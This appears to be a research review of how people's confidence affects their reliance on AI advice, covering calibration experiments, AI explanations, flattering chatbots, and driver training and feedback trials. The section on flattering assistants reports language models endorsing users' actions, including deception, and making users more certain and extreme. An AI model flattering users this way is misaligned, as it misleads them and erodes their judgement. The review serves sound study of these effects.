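| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

A study by He and colleagues concluded that people who overrate themselves rely too little on AI. The highlighted explanations used in the study did not improve accuracy or how people used the AI's advice.

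The link between overrating and refusing advice partly follows from how the researchers sorted people. They subtracted each person's actual score after the AI's advice from the score that person had estimated. Suppose everyone had estimated four out of six. Those who refused good advice and scored two would count as overrating themselves, while those who accepted it and scored five would count as underrating themselves, although they all had the same opinion of their ability. The last row of the table is also hard to explain by stubbornness alone. People who were too attached to their own answers should have kept the right ones, but the overraters kept the fewest of these.

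Asking people how sure they are before they see the AI's answer avoids this problem. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, with 27 people who solved visual puzzles. Each extra point of initial confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the AI. So confident people resist correction more, at least on the answers they feel sure of. That can be sensible, since people with any insight into their own accuracy are right more often when they feel confident.

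### What the tutorial achieved

*Knowing About Knowing* describes the tutorial in its abstract as "highly effective" at correcting people's self-assessment and at improving reliance among those who had overrated themselves. However, it reports in the introduction that the improvement in reliance and performance was not statistically significant, and the results support this.

| People who had the tutorial | Overraters: before | Overraters: after | Underraters: before | Underraters: after |
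|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 24% | 36% | 68% | 45% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 29% | 52% | 72% | 30% |

Because they were testing four hypotheses, He and colleagues set a strict significance threshold of p < 0.0125. None of the gains among the 50 overraters met it. The p-values for the measures in the table ranged from 0.020 to 0.075, and accuracy on disagreements came closest to the threshold, at 0.013. All the losses among the 37 underraters met it. When the researchers compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who had not, no measure met the threshold.

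The losses don't show that the tutorial did harm, though. He and colleagues classed people as underraters because they had scored better on the first set than they thought, which was partly luck. Regression to the mean would lower their scores on the next set, and raise the overraters' scores, with or without a tutorial. Both groups moved towards the 57% that participants averaged over the two sets. To find out what the tutorial did, the researchers would need to compare overraters who had it with overraters who did not, and do the same for underraters. They made the comparison only for all participants together.

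The same doubt applies to the claim about self-assessment. Among the 87 people whose first estimates were wrong, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14 after the tutorial. But the researchers left out everyone whose first estimate was right, so some of the improvement would probably have happened without the tutorial. The tutorial may well have helped, since it told people when they had made a mistake, but this test cannot separate its effect from chance.

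He et al. suggest two reasons why people who underrate themselves might do worse after a tutorial. They may discover they are better than they thought and then feel superior to the AI. Or they may lose faith in the AI, which gave wrong advice on two of the four tutorial questions. The second reason looks weaker, because participants' average trust in the AI stayed at about 3 out of 5.

### Who gains from the AI's help

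Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, avoided the sorting problem by measuring people's overconfidence on one set of questions and the benefit of AI on another. They asked 732 participants to judge the chance that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. A random two-thirds of them saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than 94% of people working alone, and participants knew it did better than the average person.

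Almost 80% of people working alone were overconfident, and average confidence was 10.6 percentage points higher than accuracy. The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points, from 65.5%. Among people of the same ability, those whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy gained more. People one standard deviation better calibrated gained an extra 1.4 points, a fifth of the average gain. People with low ability who knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. Even so, 68% of those who had the AI's help would have done better by copying its answers.

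The more confident people lost most on the photographs where the AI was right, and the less confident lost most where it was wrong. This is what one would expect if overconfidence leads people to refuse good corrections. Caplin and colleagues also estimated that if everyone were perfectly calibrated, the AI would reduce the gap between strong and weak performers by 61% instead of 34%. This estimate assumes that people trained to be calibrated would behave like people who already are. The researchers assigned the AI at random but did not randomly assign calibration, and people who judge themselves well may also be more careful or better with probabilities.

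The pattern appears in professionals too, but it is small. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed data on 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. Their accuracy, judged against a panel of experts, was 90.1% alone and 90.6% with AI. Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better improved by about half a percentage point more. That measure treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. On a measure that separates them, more overconfident radiologists still seemed to gain less, but the link could have been chance (p = 0.12).

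### Calibrating people before they see the advice

If miscalibration causes bad decisions about advice, correcting it before people receive the advice should help. Suppose someone is 85% sure of an answer but gets only 65% of such questions right. If an AI disagrees with a calibrated confidence of 75%, that person will keep their own answer even though the AI's is more likely to be right. They would have switched if they had known their own record.

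Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in three studies in *Are You Really Sure?*. Participants read details about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the first study, with 94 people, participants whose confidence matched their accuracy less closely ended up with more wrong answers, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

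In the second study, 241 people worked without AI while the researchers compared three remedies. One group had to say why their answer might be wrong before rating their confidence. Another could bet small sums on each answer. A third did 20 practice cases. After each case, they saw the correct answer and whether they had been over- or underconfident, and at the end they saw a summary of their accuracy at each level of confidence. Practice with feedback and looking for objections both improved calibration, but betting did not. People in the control group were the worst calibrated, yet they considered their confidence more appropriate than people in the two successful groups considered theirs.

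In the third study, Ma and colleagues gave 57 people the practice with feedback and compared them with 60 people who did not get it. Everyone then judged 20 new cases, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and gave a final answer. The AI was right 75% of the time. The feedback group was better calibrated, and its final answers were more accurate. It also made fewer errors on cases where the AI was right, which Ma and colleagues describe as less under-reliance. Over-reliance did not clearly change.

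That result probably reflects skill more than openness to correction. The feedback group had seen the correct answers to 20 practice cases, and its answers were already better than the other group's before the AI gave advice. A person who starts with more right answers has fewer chances to refuse a good correction. When people disagreed with the AI, the two groups changed their answers about equally often and were about equally accurate.

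The feedback did change when people gave in to the AI. They more often went with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This is sensible if both are well calibrated, and it reduced errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide. But it increased errors when the AI was confident but wrong, or right but unsure. Accurate self-knowledge therefore makes people depend more on the AI's confidence also being accurate.

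### Explanations in the early 2020s

Early experiments with AI explanations were disappointing. An explanation should in principle let people judge a correction on its merits, however sure they feel. In several experiments that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) collected in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, people did better with an AI that explained its answers than they did alone, but still worse than the AI by itself.

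Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. About 100 people saw each version. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation 88%. Results were similar on the other two tasks, with no clear gain from explanations.

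The AI's explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and, on two of the three tasks, less accurate when it was wrong. They gave reasons for the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, so they made all of its answers more persuasive. More persuasive answers could help an overconfident person who rejects good advice, but would also lead them to abandon some right answers.

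In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried to make people think instead of deferring to an AI, using designs called cognitive forcing functions. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the advice and its explanation at once. Others had to click to see the advice, decide for themselves first, or wait 30 seconds.

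When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing design, which made them think. The share who found the right ingredient despite the bad advice was 8% without a forcing design and 27% with one. But people who had no AI got 49% right on the same questions, so seeing the wrong answer left even those with a forcing design worse off.

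Across all the questions, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%). Accuracy on the questions where the AI was right must therefore have fallen from about 72% to 67%. People rejected more of the AI's bad advice and, it seems, more of its good advice too. Forcing designs are meant for people who trust the AI too much, and this experiment gives no evidence that they would help overconfident people.

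### Explanations from newer models

Language models can now explain their answers in fluent prose, but the effect of these explanations depends on the task. In the first of their three studies, Cohen and colleagues gave people an AI's help with visual puzzles in stages. People were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. In the second study, 100 people solved puzzles of the same type. Their accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or probabilities to the AI's answer made no clear difference.

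The third study used LSAT questions. Twenty people saw each type of help, and the AI was right on six questions out of ten.

| What people saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
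| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People given the language model's explanations accepted more good advice and corrected more bad advice, whereas older explanations had usually improved one and worsened the other. Only this group beat the 60% accuracy that people would have got by copying the AI. The evidence for their better overall accuracy is strong despite the small groups. The evidence that they corrected more wrong answers is less certain, because the article gives the same test statistic for both results, which looks like a copying mistake.

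The type of task cannot be the whole reason, because the study by He and colleagues also used logic questions in words, and its highlighted phrases had no effect. The expert's explanations in the table, which were at most two sentences long, came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where they had not helped either. Perhaps a fuller argument lets readers check each step against the text of the question and notice where it fails, which is harder when the argument describes shapes in a puzzle. People with the best explanations still missed more than half of the AI's errors.

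Explanations of an AI's reasoning may also help people see their own limits. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a 2025 study by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations improved people's self-knowledge and their decisions about what to leave to the AI, provided the explanations made clear how the AI's reasoning differed from the person's own.

### Experts and AI in practice

Most of these participants had no special skill to be proud of, but *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players, who competed in nine teams. On 1,440 occasions, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers with each system's confidence and explanation, and then gave a final answer for points. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have made them right 77.6%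 of the time.

These experts hardly ever seemed to hold stubbornly to their own answers. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with a right one from an AI, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of cases. But in about half of all cases the team had no answer or wasn't confident in it, and then it nearly always took one from an AI, which is different from accepting that it was wrong.

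When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, and suggest that strong teams were especially prone to it because expertise had made them overconfident. However, agreement between independent players is usually good evidence. The 64.5% covers only questions on which the agreement was misleading, so a team that sensibly trusted agreement would do badly on them.

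Over the tournament, the players became much better at judging which AI to believe when the two disagreed, and their accuracy rose from 27% to 75%. They were also more willing to drop a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues in the question. In 5.5% of the cases where neither the team nor either AI had started with the right answer, the team found it in discussion. An experiment that let players only keep or switch their answer would not have captured this use of a correction.

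People can respond in the same way when an AI criticises their own draft, code or plan, because they can fix the fault in a way the AI did not suggest. Some of the reported faults may not be real, as with the code checker at Facebook. An evaluation of such a tool should therefore count how many bad suggestions people accepted and how many good ones they dismissed, as well as how many fixes they made.

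The same gap makes evidence from hospitals hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported at first, and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half, and others almost none.

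The fall could mean that the radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right. It could also mean that they had stopped checking, since the number of scans each of them read per month nearly doubled over the period. Patient mortality did not change, which is somewhat reassuring, but mortality is a crude test of individual diagnoses. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot according to both radiologist and AI. Some of those first diagnoses were probably mistaken, but treatment may have dissolved other clots before the follow-up scan.

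## What AI assistance does to users' confidence in themselves

An AI system that corrects some of a person's mistakes can also hide others. Someone who works on a hard question alone usually gets stuck and may realise that they don't know enough to answer it, but a ready-made answer removes that warning. People who use AI may also mistake its ability for their own, or become more confident because it sounds confident.

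### Law-school problems with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, using the 20 LSAT logic questions that Jansen and colleagues had used to study the Dunning–Kruger effect. In the first of two studies, 246 people saw ChatGPT beside each question and had to send it at least one message before answering. On average, they got 13.0 questions right but thought they had got 16.5 right.

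The first study had no comparison group of its own, so it doesn't establish that the AI made people overconfident, although its results look that way. The second study had one, and the researchers promised everyone a small bonus for estimating their score accurately.

| Second study | With ChatGPT | Without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| People | 245 | 207 |
| Questions right, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
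| Questions they thought they had right | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Average confidence in right answers, from 0 to 100 | 86 | 78 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers, from 0 to 100 | 83 | 73 |

People who used ChatGPT scored higher and also estimated their scores higher, by about the same amount, so they overestimated themselves no more than people without it. This counts against the summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, which describes the gap between estimated and actual scores as widening with AI. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers dropped 43 of the 250 people recruited to work without AI, mostly for finishing too quickly, but only five of the 250 recruited to work with it.

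The last row is more worrying, because people with ChatGPT were ten points surer of their mistakes, although they made fewer. Someone who acts only when at least 80% sure would have held back on a typical wrong answer without ChatGPT and acted on one with it. This comparison is approximate, since the scale ran from "unsure" to "certain" and its numbers only roughly match probabilities. ChatGPT made almost no difference to discrimination. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, people were more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it.

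Much of the overestimate may have come from overrating ChatGPT. Before starting, people in the first study expected ChatGPT to solve 16.5 of the 20 questions on its own, but it averaged 13.65 when the researchers ran it 100 times. They expected to get 16.0 right with its help, and after finishing all the questions they still thought they had got 16.5. A report on ChatGPT's logical ability would correct their overestimate of it more directly than a report on their own.

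The usual difference between low and high performers seemed to disappear. Fernandes and colleagues tested this with a model of how people estimate their scores. If θ is a person's skill, on a scale where zero means getting half the questions right, the share they think they got right is

Φ((θ + b) / σ).

Here b is the optimism that everyone in the group shares, σ is the noise in their self-knowledge, and Φ converts the result back into a percentage. When σ is above 1, it pulls everyone's estimate towards the middle, so weak performers overestimate themselves and strong ones may underestimate themselves. Jansen's participants, who had no AI, had a σ of 1.78 and a b of 0.23. With ChatGPT, σ was 1.01 and b was 0.45.

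| Share of questions right | Estimate without AI | Estimate with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 47% |
| 80% | 73% | 90% |

So the pattern disappeared because strong performers now overestimated themselves too, which is not an improvement. In the raw data, the lowest scorers still overestimated themselves by 4.5 questions, compared with 1.7 for the highest scorers, partly because someone with 16 right out of 20 has little room to guess higher. The second study also found less noise with ChatGPT (1.13, compared with 1.53 without it), but its margin of error does not rule out a small Dunning–Kruger effect.

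People who said they understood the technology better overestimated their scores more. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the evidence is weaker than that. The correlations were about 0.2 in both studies, so technical knowledge accounts for only about 4% of the differences in how much people overestimated. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and people who overrate themselves would tend to overrate both their knowledge and their score.

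According to Aalto University, most people rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question. Fernandes suggests that the AI could ask users to explain their reasoning. A similar exercise made people less sure that they understood government policies, but these studies did not test it with ChatGPT.

People may be misled more seriously if they judge their own skill by work they did with AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which nearly 1,000 students practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without one, but 17% worse on a later test without AI. A version designed to protect learning, which made students set out their reasoning before it revealed answers, greatly reduced the harm. Students who used the ordinary chatbot and judged their skill by their practice marks would overestimate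 how well they would do on the test.

People who use AI don't always overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. Every group underestimated its score on average. The average gap was 0.5 questions for people who had used AI and 0.9 for people who had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Picking up confidence from an AI

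An AI can sound knowledgeable even when it is wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimate the chance that each answer was right. Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one, and some with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

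Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On a measure of that ability, people scored about 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, barely better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, scored about 75% to 78% on the same measure.

The researchers then tested wording that matched those internal probabilities, so that an answer began "I am not sure" when the model's probability was low. People became better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers. Their final answers to the exam questions didn't improve, probably because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted. The warning would be more useful to someone who could look up the answer or ask a colleague.

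Steyvers and colleagues measured people's confidence in the AI, not in themselves, and the models they used are now old. Cohen and colleagues found that a newer model's explanations helped people reject its wrong answers to law-school questions. Long explanations are therefore not always misleading, but people seem to treat length as a sign of quality whether or not it is one.

People's confidence in themselves can also move toward an AI's confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 270 people the income-guessing task that Ma and colleagues had used. Everyone judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. On their own, they were right about 64% of the time. The AI was right 80% of the time, and the confidence it displayed also averaged 80%.

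During the middle stage, people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's, even in a group that only watched it make the decisions. Some people became more confident and others less. The effect weakened after the AI was gone but did not disappear. The change was smaller among people who learned after each case whether they had been right, and by the last stage their confidence was no longer clearly closer to the AI's than at the start. Nobody judged all 120 cases alone, so practice may explain part of the change.

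Whether moving towards an AI's confidence improves a person's calibration depends on how accurate and how sure they already are. Someone who is right 64% of the time and 75% sure becomes more overconfident by moving towards an AI that is 80% sure. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 people were likewise overconfident but less sure than the AI. Another 25 were overconfident and surer than the AI, so moving towards it would have improved their calibration. The novices who judged images of white blood cells benefited in this way from a cautious classifier.

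An AI's confidence might make people less willing to accept its corrections. Among the 90 people who used the AI as an adviser, those with worse calibration more often stuck to a wrong answer when the AI had the right one (a correlation of 0.34). Li and colleagues think people who had become more confident relied more on themselves, but the same correlation would appear if people were poorly calibrated for other reasons.

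People ask AI for drafts and plans more often than for yes-or-no predictions. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had people plan events such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. In their second study, they gave AI advice to a random selection of 300 people, and those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

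That extra confidence may have been partly justified. In the first study, where 200 people chose whether to see the advice, plans made with it covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans made without it. But the researchers had secretly removed one important step from the advice. That step appeared in 15% of the plans by people who had seen the advice and 30% of the plans by those who had not. Seeing a long, mostly sensible list seems to have kept people from asking what was missing. However, the people who declined the advice were surer of their planning to begin with, so the two groups may also have differed in skill.

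Self-confident people were less likely to ask for the advice and copied less of it when they did. Sieck and Arkes studied a similar neglect of statistical aids. Relying less on the advice had one advantage here, because people who planned for themselves were less likely to repeat the AI's omission.

### Learning how far to trust an assistant

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn an AI's limits by using it, in three studies with 2,691 people and simple tasks such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. People expected a chatbot to save them about 56 seconds per task on average, but it saved 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance. On the easier tasks it made people ten seconds slower, because writing the question and reading the reply took longer than doing the task.

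Experience with the chatbot worsened both people's beliefs about it and their behaviour. The researchers had some people do two tasks with the chatbot and others do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use it for later, easy tasks. People who had already used the chatbot chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more inclined to think it was faster. A timer on the screen might have corrected this, because people had no easy way to compare how long they took with how long they would have taken otherwise.

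When people do get clear feedback, they can learn quickly. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with the AI's confidence in that answer. People judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the only useful clue was the AI's confidence.

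| AI's confidence | Right in the first 10 trials | Right in the last 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (surer when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, the best rule was to trust it only when its confidence was above 75%, and most people came close to working this out. People found the reversed scores much harder. Even late in the experiment, 44% of those who saw them had not learned to use them, apparently because they kept assuming that a more confident adviser is more often right.

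People learned when to believe this AI, whereas in the experiments on self-confidence, outcome feedback failed to make people better calibrated about themselves. Perhaps people find it easier to correct someone else's confidence than their own, because they have no pride at stake and can see the number they need to adjust. The AI's confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly than real scores usually do. Someone who knew the best rule could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time.

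An assistant that argues in conversation gives people more to judge than a number does, but they still seem to need outside feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with a language model. The model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never in the first four discussions, and the fifth measured how much people had come to trust it.

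When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, they accepted the helpful model's advice 67% of the time and the unhelpful model's 21%. Without that feedback, they accepted the unhelpful model's advice 48% of the time and the helpful model's 38%, with no reliable difference between the two. People trusted the assistant from the start and stopped only when they saw evidence that it was wrong, rather than gradually building up trust in good assistants.

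Errors were hard to notice unaided because Jones and colleagues had picked questions that students found difficult. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, when guessing would have given 50%. A doctor or programmer would catch more of an assistant's mistakes in their own field. The experiments offer some support for this, because true claims were more persuasive than false ones only among people who had been very confident in their first answer. True claims lost that advantage when the assistant gave only a hint instead of an argument. So confidence can protect people from bad advice if they have an argument to examine, and a tool that lowered everyone's confidence might weaken that protection.

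### Flattering assistants

Outside feedback is hardest to get on questions about politics, quarrels or one's own character. On these questions, AI assistants often tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading language models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

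Two experiments with 1,604 people tested the effects of sycophantic AI. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. People who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. Some participants may have been right about the conflict, in which case their extra certainty was not overconfidence.

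*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with chatbots that agreed with people's political views made those views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy (overplacement).

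People chose the agreeable chatbots over the disagreeable ones, and saw the agreeable ones as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The low scorers on the emotional intelligence test had similarly found fault with the test. An AI user who dislikes a correction can avoid it more easily than they could, by switching to another assistant or asking the same one again in a more leading way.

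People's reluctance to use blunt assistants limits how much good a corrective tool can do. Suppose a blunt assistant would make 50 in every 100 overconfident people more careful, but only 20 of the 100 would choose to use it. If those 20 responded as well as everyone else, ten people would become more careful. An experiment that assigned the assistant to all 100 would show 50 becoming more careful. With voluntary use, the number could be below ten if the people who choose blunt assistants are mostly those who already doubt themselves.

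Companies have a reason to follow their users' preferences, and models trained on user ratings may learn to flatter. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) similarly argues that AI tutors with high ratings may teach less, because students like smooth conversation and immediate answers, which can spare them the effort that learning requires. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) argues that users who feel reassured ask narrower questions and leave the checking to the AI, though it offers this as a theory, not an experimental result.

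An assistant might be able to correct people without putting them off. Rathje and colleagues found that agreeable chatbots made people more certain mainly by presenting one-sided facts, while people enjoyed them mainly because they felt validated. A chatbot could therefore be warm and still give the evidence on both sides. Jones and colleagues found that when advisers tried to change someone's mind, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, so it may help people accept corrections as well as falsehoods. But Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback improved performance less when it included praise, so a flattering correction may do less to improve the person's next attempt, even if it is easier to accept.

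## Driving, investing and diagnosis: does correction make people take fewer risks

Drivers, investors and doctors make risky decisions that leave records, such as crash reports, trades and test orders. Researchers can use these records to check whether people who learn about their limits then act more carefully. Some of the best evidence is about driving, because several trials have assigned feedback at random and then recorded how people drove.

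### Skid courses and risk compensation

Gregersen (1996), in *Young drivers' overestimation of their own skill*, compared two ways of preparing learner drivers for an emergency on a slippery road. Instructors in Stockholm gave 53 learners 30 minutes of training in a car that simulated ice. They taught one randomly chosen group to brake and swerve as skilfully as possible, and tried to convince the other group that their skill might be limited and unpredictable. A week later, the learners trained for skill rated themselves higher than the others did but performed no better. The learners were tested in a practice area, so the results don't show whether the more modest group went on to drive more carefully.

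Crash records suggest that skid courses don't reduce accidents and may increase them. Glad's *Phase 2 in the Driver Education* (1988) found that a Norwegian course in driving on slippery roads raised men's accident risk for a couple of years, while a course in driving in the dark lowered it. Neither course affected women's risk. Christensen and Glad (1996) used three methods to study a similar skid course for drivers of heavy vehicles. All three suggested that the course increased accidents, but only one gave a clear result.

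Finland made skid training compulsory in 1990. *Does increased confidence among novice drivers imply a decrease in safety?* describes a survey of 41,000 new drivers, half of whom got their licences the year before the change. About three-quarters replied, and the survey found no difference in accidents on slippery roads between drivers with and without the training. The two groups learned to drive in different years, so a harsher winter for the trained group could have hidden a small benefit.

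*How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, argues that the courses are too short to make the right reactions automatic, but drivers leave overconfident that they have mastered them and take more risks. *Measuring car drivers' skills* offers a different explanation. Norwegian drivers seemed to overestimate the danger before the course, and the course lowered their perceived risk more than their real risk. On this account, drivers are less cautious because they feel safer, which researchers call risk compensation.

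Risk compensation can make a driver less safe even if the course leaves them perfectly calibrated. Suppose a driver will accept four skids per 1,000 icy bends.

| Skids per 1,000 icy bends | Expected by the driver | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 4 | 2 |
| After the course, at the same speed | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| After the course, at the speed the driver now chooses | 4 | 4 |

Before the course, the driver overestimated the danger and so drove more slowly. The course corrects that estimate and makes them slightly more skilful. They then speed up until they expect four skids again, and skid twice as often as before.

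Training can also raise crash rates without changing how anyone drives. Farmer and Wells (2015), in *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training*, describe an American trial of driver education from around 1980. Two re-analyses found that the trained students got their licences sooner, so they spent more time on the road and were more likely to crash.

Safety devices sometimes encourage risk too. Wilde's book *Target Risk* describes a study of taxis in Munich, some of which had anti-lock brakes. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the others, and their drivers took corners more sharply, according to observers posing as passengers. Drivers do not always offset the benefit of a safety device by taking more risks. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, has greatly reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes,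 perhaps because drivers seldom notice it working.

### Courses about a driver's limits

Some newer courses try to teach caution instead of skid control. Farmer and Wells tested one in Maryland. Instructors made a car lose its grip at 10 to 20 miles per hour so that students could see the value of slowing down and steering smoothly. Farmer and Wells offered a free 90-minute lesson to 1,481 driving school graduates, aged 16 or 17, chosen at random from 2,976. Over the next two years, those who were offered the lesson had 8.7 crashes per 100,000 days, compared with 8.6 for the rest.

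Only 234 of the 1,481 people offered the lesson (16%) took it. Even if it had halved their crashes, total crashes among everyone offered it would have fallen by about 8%, too small a drop to detect reliably when the trial's margin of error ran from 24% fewer crashes to 34% more. The trial therefore shows that a voluntary offer did little for road safety, but not whether the lesson itself works.

The students who took the lesson had 26% fewer crashes than those who declined it (6.7 against 9.1 per 100,000 days). The lesson may not have caused the difference, because careful students may have been more likely to accept it and the lower rate is based on only 12 crashes.

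A much larger Australian trial also had difficulty keeping people involved. *Outcome evaluation of the P Drivers Program* (2024) reports that researchers recruited 35,109 newly licensed drivers and assigned some of them to a course lasting three to six weeks. They analysed only the 5,229 people who completed every requirement. A year later, drivers who had taken the course were more aware of what causes crashes and more inclined to say they would drive safely. But they had no fewer crashes than the control group and more recorded traffic infringements.

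They also admitted to more violations and more risky driving. The course could have made them more honest or more observant about their mistakes, but that would not explain the official infringements. The heavy dropout is also unlikely to have made the course look bad, since the people who finished it were probably more conscientious than average. Still, with so many people missing, it is unclear whether the course caused the extra infringements.

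### Recorders that report to the driver or to parents

In-car recorders can give more personal feedback than a course. They detect speeding, hard braking and sudden acceleration, and can alert the driver or send reports to someone else. Three randomised trials with teenagers compared these types of feedback: Farmer, Kirley and McCartt (2010), in *Effects of in-vehicle monitoring on the driving behavior of teenagers*; Creaser, Morris and colleagues (2015), in *Teen Driver Support System (TDSS) Field Operational Test*; and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors*.

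| Trial | Feedback to the teenager only | Parents informed as well |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer and colleagues: 85 teenagers | No consistent fall in speeding | Speeding fell consistently if teenagers got alerts and believed they could avoid a report by slowing down |
| Creaser and colleagues: 300 teenagers, 12 months | Less speeding than with no feedback | Less speeding, and fewer harsh manoeuvres than in either other group |
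| Yang and colleagues: 240 teenagers, 6 months | Risky events down 2% (could be chance); share of miles spent speeding down 36% | Risky events down 32%; share of miles spent speeding down 46% |

All the teenagers in Yang and colleagues' trial had recently received a traffic ticket in Ohio. Those who got feedback heard an alert when they braked hard, accelerated suddenly or drove above 75 miles per hour, and received a report every two weeks. The alerts seem to have shortened spells of speeding without preventing them. In the third group, parents could also see the reports, and a traffic safety specialist taught them how to discuss driving without lecturing. The trial can't separate the effect of parents seeing the reports from the effect of these conversations.

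The teenagers may have driven more carefully just to avoid trouble at home. Yang and colleagues surveyed families about their conversations but did not measure how skilled the teenagers thought they were. Creaser and colleagues' system warned teenagers several times before texting their parents, so even a driver who thought the speed was safe had a reason to slow down.

Drivers also rate their own skill and safety lower when they expect an objective assessment, according to *Optimism Bias*, a review of ways to make drivers less optimistic. However, these are self-reports, so drivers may just be avoiding embarrassment rather than thinking less of their skill.

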